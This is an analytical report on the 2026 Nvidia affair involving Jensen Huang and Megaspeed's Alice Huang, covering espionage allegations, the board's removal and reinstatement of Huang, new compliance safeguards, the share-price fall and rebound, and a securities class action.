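*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche told journalists in November that his department had yet to decide whether Alice Huang had spied for China, and that it was "investigating or looking at it". This is compatible with what the unnamed officials say, because an intelligence agency can judge that somebody is probably an asset from intercepts that prosecutors could never show a jury. Blanche also had a political reason to be cautious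 as well as a legal one, since he serves a president who has questioned the allegation.

On 23 November Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. That doesn't show whether Alice Huang was a spy, because someone targeted by a foreign agency through an affair may not have broken any law.

Singapore's decision not to charge Alice Huang doesn't settle the intelligence allegations either. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the police did not investigate her for espionage.

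A trial that might settle the allegations is unlikely. Bloomberg has reported that Alice Huang is in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. American investigators therefore can't compel her to answer questions, and if prosecutors charged her, the case would probably stay open as long as she remained there.

### Favourable treatment of a customer

Favourable treatment would mean that Nvidia gave Megaspeed chips, terms or leniency it would not have given a similar customer. The most valuable favour would probably have been early delivery, which would not show up as a discount, because demand for Blackwell chips exceeded supply when Megaspeed was buying them.

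The clearest evidence of favouritism would be messages in which Jensen Huang or his office asked staff to speed up Megaspeed's orders, approve its partner status or go easy on its vetting. Investigators would also need to compare Megaspeed's approval time, chip allocation and terms with those of other new partners of about the same size. This comparison could reveal favouritism that nobody asked for, since sales staff who had seen the chief executive socialise with a customer might have hurried her orders on their own initiative.

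None of this material is public. The four-day approval is the most suggestive fact available, but nobody has published how long Nvidia took to approve its other partners. If it approved most of them within a week, Megaspeed got no special treatment. Since Megaspeed was the largest buyer in South-East Asia, Nvidia also had a good commercial reason to treat it well, even without any help from Huang.

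Favouritism would have cost Nvidia little revenue, since another customer would have bought the chips, but it would weaken Nvidia's defence that it vetted Megaspeed properly. If an email showed that someone had skipped a check because the customer was close to the chief executive, it would help prosecutors argue that Nvidia had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

Jensen Huang's own knowledge could cause a similar problem. Employees told The Wall Street Journal that Alice Huang kept running Megaspeed after she resigned as a director, according to Scribner. If Jensen Huang knew that she was still in charge, and where she was working from, the government could argue that Nvidia knew too, because courts generally attribute to a company what its senior officers learn in the course of their work. It would be harder to attribute to Nvidia something she had told him in private. Whatever he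 knew, the secrecy of the affair was a failure of control, because colleagues who were unaware of the conflict of interest could not take him off the account.

### Access to confidential information

Alice Huang could have been useful to Beijing just by talking to Jensen Huang, who was a more obvious source of information than chip design files, which are enormous and which a chief executive is unlikely to carry around. He knew Nvidia's release plans, its production problems and which customers were going to get scarce chips. He also discussed export rules with Trump and other officials, and a Chinese buyer deciding whether to stockpile chips would have paid well for early notice of a change.

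Three kinds of evidence could show a leak: messages between the two of them, a forensic examination of Huang's phones, computers and accounts, and the American intercepts. The intercepts may be the best of these. If surveillance of Alice Huang picked up Huang, US agencies may have a record of some of what he told her, and possibly of what she passed on. (Members of Congress later questioned Huang about his devices.)

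No such evidence has been published. Scribner wrote on 9 November that it was still unclear whether Alice Huang had obtained any information from him, and Newsroom America cites Newsweek as reporting that nobody had proved she gained an advantage for Beijing. The absence of a leak about stolen secrets counts slightly in Nvidia's favour, because officials have disclosed the surveillance, the ministry involved and the length of the contact, and one of them would probably have mentioned a serious loss if they knew of one. But agencies guard the content of an intercept more closely than any other detail.

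US officials never gave Jensen Huang a "defensive briefing", a warning that the government can give to someone whom a foreign intelligence service is targeting, according to The New York Times. The Commerce Department's earlier warnings to Nvidia were about Megaspeed's chips, so Nvidia can say that it ignored no warning about spying. But without such a warning, its security staff had no particular reason to examine Huang's devices or ask what he was discussing with a customer, so any leak could have gone on for longer.

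It would be even harder to show that Alice Huang had changed Jensen Huang's opinions, the other reported aim of the operation. He had long supported sales to China, which suited Nvidia's interests, so he would probably have said much the same in public if he had never met her.

### Nvidia's first responses

Nvidia first had to explain Jensen Huang's contact with Alice Huang in October 2025, a year before the affair became public. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that Nvidia's field staff often entertained groups of customers at conferences and sometimes asked Jensen Huang to drop in. This was a reasonable account of the Taipei party, but a seriously incomplete one if the affair had already begun, though Rizzo may well not have known about it.

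The Financial Times reported that Jensen Huang's daughter, who works at Nvidia, was closely involved in shaping the company's public defence of its ties to Megaspeed. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it (AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang's daughter helped steer Nvidia response to Megaspeed scrutiny*, 2026). If the report is right, her role was a problem whether or not she knew of the affair, because somebody preparing that defence needed to ask the chief executive blunt questions about his dealings with the customer, and his daughter was badly placed to do so.

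Jensen Huang at first described the relationship as normal interactions with a business customer. He admitted infidelity on 8 November, ten days after the first report that US officials considered Alice Huang an asset. The delay gave investigators a reason to doubt his other assurances about Megaspeed.

The board answered the same day. In a statement that Nvidia published, the board said a committee of independent directors would oversee an investigation with the help of outside lawyers. It also declared its confidence in Huang before those lawyers had started work. The company said he was "committed to continuing to lead NVIDIA" (ABC News, *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations*, 2026), but he resigned four days later.

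On 10 November Nvidia announced that its independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to investigate. The stated reason was the reporting that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board promised to examine "all available information", but it did not say whether that included how Nvidia had treated Megaspeed as a customer. Trump later described the internal investigation instead as one into Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

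Kim's team can read Nvidia's emails, examine company devices and compare Megaspeed's orders with those of other partners, so it should be able to find out whether Megaspeed got special treatment, if the board lets it look. It would find it much harder to establish whether Alice Huang was a spy, because it can't compel her to talk and private lawyers would not normally see classified intercepts. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the investigation is continuing after Jensen Huang's return and that he has promised to cooperate. Any employee with evidence against him would have to give it while he is again chief executive.

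## How Nvidia's board removed and reinstated its chief executive

The board that ordered Kim's investigation reversed itself twice in 15 days without publishing any of its findings. It declared its confidence in Huang on 8 November, accepted his resignation on 12 November, ruled out his return on 17 November and rehired him on 23 November. These decisions affect Nvidia's exposure because only the directors can discipline a chief executive.

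### The resignation

Nvidia announced the resignation on the morning of 12 November, the day after The New York Times reported the second affair. The company called Huang's contributions "profound" and gave no reason for his departure. Martin noticed that the announcement did not quote Huang. secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026), which summarises Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator, gives 11 November as the date the resignation took effect. Some accounts therefore say he was away for 12 days and others say 11.

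Officially, Huang left voluntarily. *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (Tian, 2026) describes his departure as a dismissal. Both accounts could be true, since directors often let a chief executive resign instead of firing them. Nvidia has not published what the directors told Huang before he left.

Colette Kress, who had run Nvidia's finances since 2013, kept that job while serving as interim chief executive. One person can hold both jobs for a few weeks, but the arrangement left nobody above the finance chief to question her figures. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Huang was 63 and had led Nvidia for 33 years. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Linda Ford, head of the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, as saying that the directors had made no succession plan before the crisis.

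Harvey Jones's appointment as chair has lasted longer. Nvidia had never had a board chair, and according to Kahn, as many as 60 people reported directly to Huang. A chair usually runs the board's meetings and sets its agenda, which gives the other directors a leader who isn't the chief executive. But Jones has been a director since 1993, and he used to run Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software that had Nvidia as a customer.

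### Ruling out a return

On 17 November Huang wrote on X that he "would be honored" to come back. Hours later, Jones opened Nvidia's quarterly earnings call by announcing that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*).

Jones also gave a reason for the resignation for the first time. He said Huang had resigned voluntarily after news emerged of personal conduct that violated Nvidia's code of conduct and its norms. He did not specify the conduct, but the affair with the Nvidia executive seems to fit best. *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) says the executive reportedly answered directly to Huang, which most American companies would treat as grounds for dismissal. The affair with Alice Huang might also have broken the code, as a conflict of interest involving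 a customer.

Jones said the board had hired a search firm, and he refused to take questions about the resignation or the investigation. None of the eight analysts on the call pressed him. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest by asking about the leadership transition and staff retention, and Kress replied that employees held "diverse opinions".

The directors were divided too. *'We've got this'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that three of them were already pushing for Huang's return and that he had spoken to at least one director before Nvidia published its results. This is consistent with Jones's statement, which said the board had accepted the resignation unanimously but did not claim it was unanimous about refusing to take Huang back. If Semafor was right, Huang's three supporters needed three more votes for a majority of the ten remaining directors,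 and within six days they had won over all seven of the others.

### Six days of pressure

Huang's supporters started an online petition for his return. More than 200,000 people signed it, according to a figure from The Verge cited in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after US government 'input'* (Varghese, 2026). They included Elon Musk, Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator and Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber. Current and former Nvidia employees and investors also signed, but no published breakdown shows how many. Nvidia employs far fewer than 200,000 people, so the total is a poor guide to what its staff wanted.

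Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, wrote on Friday 20 November that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that admiration may not have been the only motive for backing Huang. Nvidia invests in many AI companies, and some investors feared that this support would weaken or collapse without him. Nvidia's shareholders put more direct pressure on the board because the shares fell sharply that week.

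President Trump said the same Friday that Nvidia should rehire Huang "if they were smart". He spoke to Huang on Sunday, and by Trump's account Huang promised to work harder than before. On Monday Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", Huamani and Madhani report.

Accounts of that interview disagree about how Trump reached the directors. Kahn writes that Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Bomey writes that he confirmed speaking to the board "directly and indirectly". Huamani and Madhani write that he declined to say whether he had called in, and quote him as saying, "Basically, I was represented at the board." The difference matters because directors would find it harder to refuse a president who is on the line than to discount a message from one of his officials. Nobody disputes that he intervened, and a White House spokesperson told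 Kahn's magazine, Fortune, that Trump was "totally involved".

### What the board gave as its reasons

Nvidia announced the reinstatement shortly before the stock market opened on 23 November. The vote was unanimous, and Huang regained his seat on the board as well as his job. Jones said Huang's return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

The announcement gave two more specific reasons for reinstating Huang. Discussions and meetings with him had satisfied the directors about his "candor and ability to lead", and "input" from senior US officials had left them confident that his return would not endanger national security.

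The security finding relies on what government officials told Nvidia's board. Nvidia has not named the officials or disclosed what they said, and it cited no evidence of its own. According to Trump, his administration assured Nvidia that it had no national security concerns about Huang's return. The attorney general's reported assurance about unlawful conduct adds little support to the finding, since a foreign agency can blackmail an executive who has broken no law.

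The finding may still be correct. A widely reported affair is no longer much use for blackmail, and the directors were sensible to ask the government, whose agencies hold intercepts that no company can see. But the officials served a president who was publicly demanding the outcome they were helping to justify. Nvidia's wording could describe either a written assessment by career intelligence analysts, which would deserve a lot of weight, or a reassuring call from a political appointee, which would deserve very little.

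The board also had no security experts of its own ready to test what it heard. According to Nvidia, the national security committee it had set up six days earlier was still engaging lawyers on the day of the reinstatement, and those lawyers had yet to hire specialist advisers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), three Republican chairmen of House committees said that the board's "brief internal investigation" and its decision did not erase the national security questions. The chairmen may have mistaken the directors' talks with Huang for Kim's investigation, which was still going on.

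The finding about candour is also puzzling because it didn't address the stated reason for Huang's resignation. On 17 November Jones had attributed the resignation to Huang's breach of the code of conduct, but on the 23rd the board announced that it was satisfied with his honesty. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert formerly at the University of Delaware, told Bomey that Huang had hidden the affair with Alice Huang from the board, so the directors had good reason to question him about it. But nothing they learned about his honesty could undo the breach. They may have thought that losing his job for 11 days was punishment enough, but they didn't say so, and Nvidia announced no fine, pay cut or special condition for his return.

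### The safeguards

Nvidia presented the reinstatement with three safeguards, two of which it had already announced. In the table, the "Answers to" entries for the two committees reflect whom board committees usually answer to.

| Safeguard | Members | Answers to | What Nvidia has not promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation committee | Independent directors whom Nvidia has not named, with Kim's team | The full board | A deadline, or publication of the findings |
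| National Security and Export Control Committee | Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal, John Dabiri | The full board | Public reports, or a power to stop sales |
| Chief compliance officer | Vacant | The board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | A date for filling the post, or a power to stop sales |

The investigation concerns the reported foreign intelligence effort against Huang. Nvidia promised on 8 November to provide updates "as appropriate", and on 23 November the board repeated that the investigation would "proceed to conclusion". Neither promise obliges the company to publish any of the findings or share them with Congress. The board has legal reasons to keep a full report private, because publishing one could waive the confidentiality of the lawyers' work and give useful material to people suing the company. Outsiders will probably get a short summary at most.

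Huang's return to the board creates a further difficulty, because he would normally be among the directors who receive the committee's findings. The other directors can exclude him from those discussions, and it would be very odd if they didn't, but Nvidia has not announced that they will.

Nvidia set up the permanent National Security and Export Control Committee on 17 November to oversee national security policy, export compliance and the risks of global trade. It will meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management. Johnson, a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, is a good choice as chair because she joined the board in July 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and has no past decisions about that customer to defend. Neal is the board's lead independent director, but he is also chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm, and has advised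 the company on governance. Dabiri is an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology whose laboratory studies fluid mechanics. None of the three is known for work on export controls, so the committee's success will depend heavily on the outside experts.

The National Security Team and the Global Trade Compliance Team do the daily work. When Nvidia created the committee, it said that both teams would report directly to it and, on day-to-day operations, to Kress as interim chief executive. Six days later Kress no longer held that post, and Nvidia did not say who would oversee the teams' daily operations in her place. That responsibility presumably passed to Huang along with the job. If so, the people who check buyers like Megaspeed now answer day to day to a man who had an affair with Megaspeed's former boss. Their direct line to the committee is therefore the most valuable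 part of the arrangement, since it lets them raise concerns without going through him.

The chief compliance officer will oversee compliance across the company and report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which should allow the officer to raise a complaint about Huang without going through him. But a different committee oversees export compliance, and Nvidia has not explained how the officer and the trade teams will work together. It also has not said who could dismiss the officer, who would be much less independent if Huang had that power.

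If a member of the trade compliance team found signs in February that a server maker was buying chips for Megaspeed, the team could warn Johnson's committee even if Huang wanted the sale to go ahead. But the committee need only meet once a quarter. If the shipment were due to leave in three weeks, the chips might reach Malaysia before the directors had discussed them, unless they held a special meeting. A chief compliance officer could act faster, provided that Nvidia had hired one by then and given the officer authority over shipments.

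### The case against the board, and for it

Critics object most to President Trump's part in the decision to reinstate Huang. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, who called the episode "the mark of crony capitalism". He argued that an independent board means little if a president can tell it what to do. Peter Cohan of Babson College argued more narrowly that the directors should have listened to Trump's request and then stuck to their decision to remove Huang.

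Cohan's version is more persuasive, because there is nothing improper about hearing a president's views. It is much harder to tell whether those views decided the vote. Shareholders were pushing the same way, and a board that cared only about the share price might have rehired Huang even if Trump had said nothing. Still, Nvidia needs the administration's permission to sell many of its chips abroad, and the Justice Department is investigating its former customer. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened the board, but directors could see without a threat that refusing to reinstate Huang might harm the company.

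Despite Trump's support, Nvidia still faces an investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, into whether chips or confidential information went to China and whether the company misled investors. Bonta told CNBC that the president's intervention "does not bode well" for impartial federal law enforcement.

Accountability is the other main complaint. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, told Bomey that "just because Jensen Huang is indispensable doesn't mean he should be unaccountable". A board's strongest sanction is to remove the chief executive, and this one could not keep Huang out for two weeks, so he now has less reason to fear removal. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale has studied boards for five decades and, according to Tian, has never seen a weaker one. He thinks other executives will also feel free to break the rules on relationships, and he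 called on all the directors to resign. Experts who spoke to CBS News for *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* also doubted that Nvidia is committed to enforcing its own rules.

Some critics blame the board's composition. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School, in England, told Huamani and Chan that directors stop being independent after about eight years. By that standard, half of Nvidia's ten outside directors have stayed too long. Jones, Mark Stevens and Tench Coxe have served for 33 years, Brooke Seawell for 29 and Dawn Hudson for 13. Stevens and Coxe were venture capitalists who invested early in Nvidia. The stock exchange's rules require a majority of independent directors but set no limit on length of service.

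Long service does not fully explain the board's actions. The same ten people accepted Huang's resignation unanimously, which a board of loyal old friends would not be expected to do. Their long association may have made it easier to forgive him later, but the newer directors also voted for his return.

The board's defenders mostly appeal to shareholders' interests. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Kahn that a board's job is to generate long-term value for shareholders, and that the market's very positive reaction suggested it had done so. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, said that Huang's continued absence would have hurt the company more than his return. This argument is serious because directors who keep out the person most shareholders want in charge, in order to make a point about discipline, do so at shareholders' expense.

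But one morning's share price is weak evidence of long-term value, particularly when much of the rise only reversed the fall after Huang's departure. It also couldn't reflect whatever Kim's team might later find. Lindsey Stewart of the investment research firm Morningstar expected many investors to welcome Huang back but said the decision left questions about oversight of the company's main risks unanswered. The board could have met part of the shareholders' demand by announcing that it would consider reinstating Huang after the investigation. That would have meant more weeks of uncertainty, with no guarantee that the shares would recover in the meantime.

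Reinstating Huang probably creates little legal risk for the directors by itself. Nvidia is a Delaware corporation, and courts there rarely overrule a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. A shareholder who sued would probably argue that the directors hadn't informed themselves, because they acted before their own investigators had reported. Delaware directors must also make a good-faith effort to oversee whether the company obeys the law. If they ignored clear warnings about chip diversion, they could face far more legal risk for that than for reinstating Huang. The new committee should improve oversight in future, but it can't undo any failures in 2024 and 2025.

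Inside the company, the reversal was hardest on Kress. Bomey writes that, according to Bloomberg, the board did not consult Nvidia's senior leadership and told them only at the last minute. Kress had reportedly clashed with Huang over some of his most aggressive financing plans before she replaced him, and she is now his finance chief again. Elson said that in her place he would leave. Nvidia thanked her for "outstanding service" and said she would stay. If she left, Nvidia would lose the only other person who has recently run it, and the board still has not announced a succession plan.

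### The comparison with OpenAI

Huamani and Madhani compare Huang's return with Sam Altman's at OpenAI. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and agreed to take him back five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Both boards acted over their chief executive's conduct and then learned how much of the company's value people attributed to him.

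OpenAI's directors had a better legal argument for holding out than Nvidia's, because they ran a non-profit with a duty to its mission. Nvidia's directors have to answer to shareholders who were losing money.

OpenAI's reversal nevertheless had greater consequences for its board. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left as part of the settlement. Altman returned without a board seat and regained it in March 2024, after outside lawyers had finished reviewing the affair. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings. At Nvidia, all ten directors stayed, and Huang regained his board seat while the lawyers were still investigating him.

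## The share price and the shareholder lawsuit

Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, then jumped by a third on the morning the board brought Huang back. The affair and its consequences probably account directly for between a quarter and a third of the fall, and may have worsened the rest. Shareholders are suing, but the law will probably limit them to recovering a small part of their losses.

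### Prices from the October record to Huang's return

The record close of $239.24 comes from Dow Jones data in Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). The prices for 3 to 6 November come from two automated market notes, Edgeman's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 3.2%* (2026) and Rich's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Up 2.8%* (2026). Those for 9 to 12 November come from an investor's legal complaint, as summarised in Levine's *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (2026). The closes for 30 October, 11 November and 13 November are calculated from published price changes.

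| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | | Record close |
| 30 October | About $204.60 | | The day after The New York Times' first report |
| 3 November | $206.69 | +2.3% | US midterm elections |
| 4 November | $200.13 | −3.2% | The day after the elections |
| 5 November | $181.60 | −9.3% | AI shares fall over the election results |
| 6 November | $186.64 | +2.8% | AI shares recover a little |
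| 9 November | $178.67 | −4.3% | First trading day after Huang's admission |
| 10 November | $168.89 | −5.5% | Coverage of alleged chip shipments to Chinese firms |
| 11 November | $173.73 | +2.9% | Report of a second affair, after the close |
| 12 November | $166.19 | −4.3% | Huang's resignation |
| 13 November | $162.85 | −2.0% | HSBC downgrades the shares |
| 17 November | Between $145.98 and $162.85 | Down | Quarterly results, after the close |
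| 19 November | $145.98 | Down | AI shares keep falling |
| 20 November | $125.53 | −14.0% | AI shares plunge |
| 23 November | $167.16 in early trading, not a close | +33.2% | Reinstatement, then the blacklisting after the close |

A 33.2% rise to $167.16 implies a previous close of about $125.50, which matches the 20 November price in *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The shares were then 47.5% below their record and needed to rise 91% to regain it. After the rebound they were still 30% below the record and needed to rise another 43%.

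Varghese says the rebound added roughly $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. That implies about 24 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes its market value by about $24 billion.

The widely quoted 8.6% fall on the report of a second affair is not in the table because it happened after the market closed on 11 November. Mills and Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia sinks after report implicates CEO Jensen Huang in 2nd affair*, recorded a fall of nearly 7% by 7 p.m., and FXNews' *Nvidia falls more than 8% after hours* (2026) cites Reuters for the larger figure. Few people trade after hours, so a few orders can move the price a long way. The next day the shares dropped as low as $148.80, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). They then recovered most of that loss and closed 4.3% down on the day Huang left.

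### How much of the fall was about Huang

Nvidia's shares fell $113.71 from their record high to the low, and much of that drop came before anyone outside the government and Nvidia was talking about an affair.

| Period | Fall per share | Part of the total fall | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 30 October | $34.60 | 30% | Nearly all before the first report |
| 30 October to 6 November | $18.00 | 16% | The midterm elections |
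| 6 to 13 November | $23.80 | 21% | The admission, the second affair and the resignation |
| 13 to 20 November | $37.30 | 33% | The AI sell-off and the board's refusal to rehire Huang |

The first report seems to have done little damage. The shares closed slightly higher on 3 November than on 30 October, two trading days earlier. The big fall on 5 November had a different cause. According to Rahman (2026), in *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*, investors worried that the Democrats' large victory in the midterms would slow the building of AI data centres.

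Mills and Bomey wrote on 11 November that Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in value since the first report. That figure is correct, but about $445 billion of the loss came on 5 November, and the shares regained only part of that the next day.

Analysts usually isolate the effect of one piece of news by comparing a share with similar ones on the same day. The clearest result is from Monday 9 November, when Nvidia fell 4.3% while other chip shares rallied, according to CNA's *Jensen Huang affair weighs on Nvidia shares as other chip stocks rally* (2026). Hardly anything except Huang's admission and the board's investigation can explain the gap. Comparing Nvidia with a chip index would isolate the effect less well, because Nvidia makes up a large part of most chip indexes.

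Nvidia's share price fell $23.80, or 12.7%, between 6 and 13 November, a loss of some $570 billion in market value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq gained over the same week, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up*, so nearly all of Nvidia's fall was probably specific to the company. Its rival AMD rose on the day Huang resigned. On the Friday, AMD fell 8.75%, erasing that gain, while Nvidia lost only 2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). By then the selling was spreading through the AI industry.

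The following week's fall is much harder to divide between the market and Nvidia's own troubles. Nvidia lost 22.9%, while the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost 10.4%. Nvidia's shares normally swing more than the index. If they move one and a half to two times as much, the market alone would account for a fall of 16% to 21%, leaving two to seven percentage points for Nvidia's own troubles. Adding this to the previous week's figure puts the loss from those troubles at $27 to $36 a share, or about a quarter to a third of the total fall.

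Investors had many other reasons to sell that week. 财联社 quotes Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, who saw a repricing of AI shares as data-centre construction slowed and funding shrank. A Federal Reserve official had also said she was open to raising interest rates at consecutive meetings. AP's *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) reports that shares in the AI developer Anthropic, which had just begun trading, fell too. The Nasdaq dropped 1,261 points, or 5.3%, on 20 November (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*).

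But the estimate of a quarter to a third assumes that Huang's departure had no effect on the rest of the market, and it may well have had one. Nvidia invests in AI companies and helps some customers buy its chips by guaranteeing their borrowing. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, told Xinhua that this financing was "now over" and called the change "a short-term death blow to the industry". If other investors agreed, Huang's departure helped cause the wider fall, and subtracting the market's movement removes part of the departure's effect.

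The rebound supports this reading. The shares regained $41.63 on the morning of his return, more than the estimated loss from his resignation. Other technology shares also rose, and Sam North, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told Varghese that Huang's return showed "how much of the AI trade still rests on one man". Some of the rise was probably a correction of panic selling on the Friday. The shares returned almost exactly to their closing price on the day he resigned, so investors seem to have reversed the fall caused by his departure but not the earlier losses from the affair.

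### Fear of penalties, and what analysts made of it

Legal trouble may have contributed most on 10 November. The Business Times' *Nvidia heads for US$470 billion two-day wipeout as CEO affair fallout deepens* (2026) cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach Chinese firms. No authority has established this. The shares fell $9.78 that day, bringing the two-day loss at the close to about $425 billion, a little below the figure in the headline.

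Fines alone could not justify a fall of that size. The maximum civil penalty for all the shipments The New York Times counted is just under $4 billion, or about 17 cents a share. For the whole $7.5 billion, it would be about 63 cents a share. Unless investors overreacted, they must have been worried about something bigger, such as losing Huang or much tighter export limits.

Some analysts told CNA that Nvidia's underlying business was still strong. Others warned that a long inquiry could delay decisions at the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s shares slide as chip giant probes CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The bank HSBC made the sharpest change on 13 November, when it stopped recommending the shares and cut its target price from $360 to $170, four days before Nvidia reported the best quarter in its history.

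### The November results

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected $109.1 billion, and adjusted profit of $2.68 a share also beat their forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia posts $115.8 billion revenue in first quarter since Huang resignation* (2026). The shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading, even though the board had ruled out Huang's return the same evening, according to *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026).

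That gain did not last a day. 财联社 reported that 20 November was the seventh daily fall in a row, so the shares must have closed lower on the 18th than on the 17th. One likely reason is that the quarter, as Hanson notes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, ended days before the scandal broke, while Huang was still in charge. The figures show enormous demand for Nvidia's chips in October, but not whether any customer hesitated in November. The results for the quarter ending in January 2027 will be the first test of whether demand held up.

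The results also give limited information about export risk, because they cover sales up to 25 October, before the Commerce Department introduced its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries in mid-November.

Nvidia's results are more informative about the loss of Megaspeed as a customer. Nvidia doubled its revenue more than a year after it says it stopped selling to the company. At the October rate, Nvidia takes in about $1.3 billion a day, so the lost sales are too small to show in the results.

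### Whether the blacklisting moved the price

News of the blacklisting came out almost an hour after the market closed on 23 November, so it played no part in that day's 33% jump. Investors could not respond in normal trading until the 24th.

Investors had little to respond to. If the listing had cost Nvidia $2 billion of sales a year, that would be about 0.4% of its revenue at the October rate, and a proportional fall in the share price would be about 70 cents. Nvidia's shares moved by at least 2%, or more than $3 at a price of $167, on every day in the table for which the change is known, so a 70-cent fall would not be noticeable. Nvidia had also already given up the sales.

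The wider market would have obscured a small reaction in any case. AI shares were retreating again on 25 November, when the rule was published, though the pullback eased during the day (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026). Two days later Nvidia opened 1.6% higher (EconoTimes, *Nasdaq Leads U.S. Stocks Higher After Thanksgiving*, 2026). The listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex gave investors more reason to worry, because it could provoke Chinese retaliation, but these prices show no clear sign of that worry either.

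### The class action

Mark Kistenmacher, an Nvidia shareholder, sued the company and Huang in federal court in California on 9 November, the day after Huang's admission. He wants to represent everyone who bought Nvidia securities during the period when he says the company was misleading investors. *Investor sues Nvidia over Huang's ties to suspected spy after 4.27% drop* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this period originally began on 9 October 2025. An amended complaint, filed four days after the first, moved the start back to 19 December 2024 and the end forward to 12 November 2026.

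The complaint disputes Nvidia's assurance in October 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed, and Huang's description of his dealings with the company as "normal", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026). It also accuses Nvidia of hiding the risks created by Huang's relationships with Alice Huang and with employees who reported to him. Most of the evidence comes from press reports. Levine notes that the complaint also quotes some material that helps the defence, including the Singapore police's conclusion that they had too little evidence against the Megaspeed executive.

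Nvidia had not answered the suit in court by 17 November, and it has little reason to hurry. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask to lead the case, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Have Jan. 8 Deadline to Seek Lead-Plaintiff Role* (2026). The investor Judge Charles Breyer chooses will then probably file a new complaint, which Nvidia will probably ask the judge to dismiss.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

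The suit relies mainly on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which bans fraud in the buying and selling of shares. The plaintiffs must show that the defendants knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that investors relied on it, and that they lost money because the truth came out. Section 20(a) can make Huang liable for violations by people he controlled.

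The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, so the plaintiffs cannot win just by showing that Nvidia kept an affair secret. They need statements that became misleading because of what Nvidia left out. Huang's word "normal" is a good candidate if he was having an affair with the customer's chief executive. The claim about diversion is harder to challenge because Nvidia's staff may have found none.

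Nvidia's hidden ban on sales to Megaspeed would help the plaintiffs. An investor who heard that Nvidia had found no diversion would have wanted to know that it had also stopped supplying Megaspeed. The government revealed the ban in its joint statement only after Kistenmacher had amended his complaint, so the next version will probably emphasize the ban much more. But the statement also came after the period the suit covers, so the plaintiffs may have to extend that period to claim a loss from the disclosure.

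Huang certainly knew about his own relationship, but a spokesman made the statement about diversion. To prove intent for that statement, the plaintiffs would have to show that the spokesman, or a senior person who approved it, knew it was misleading or recklessly ignored that it was.

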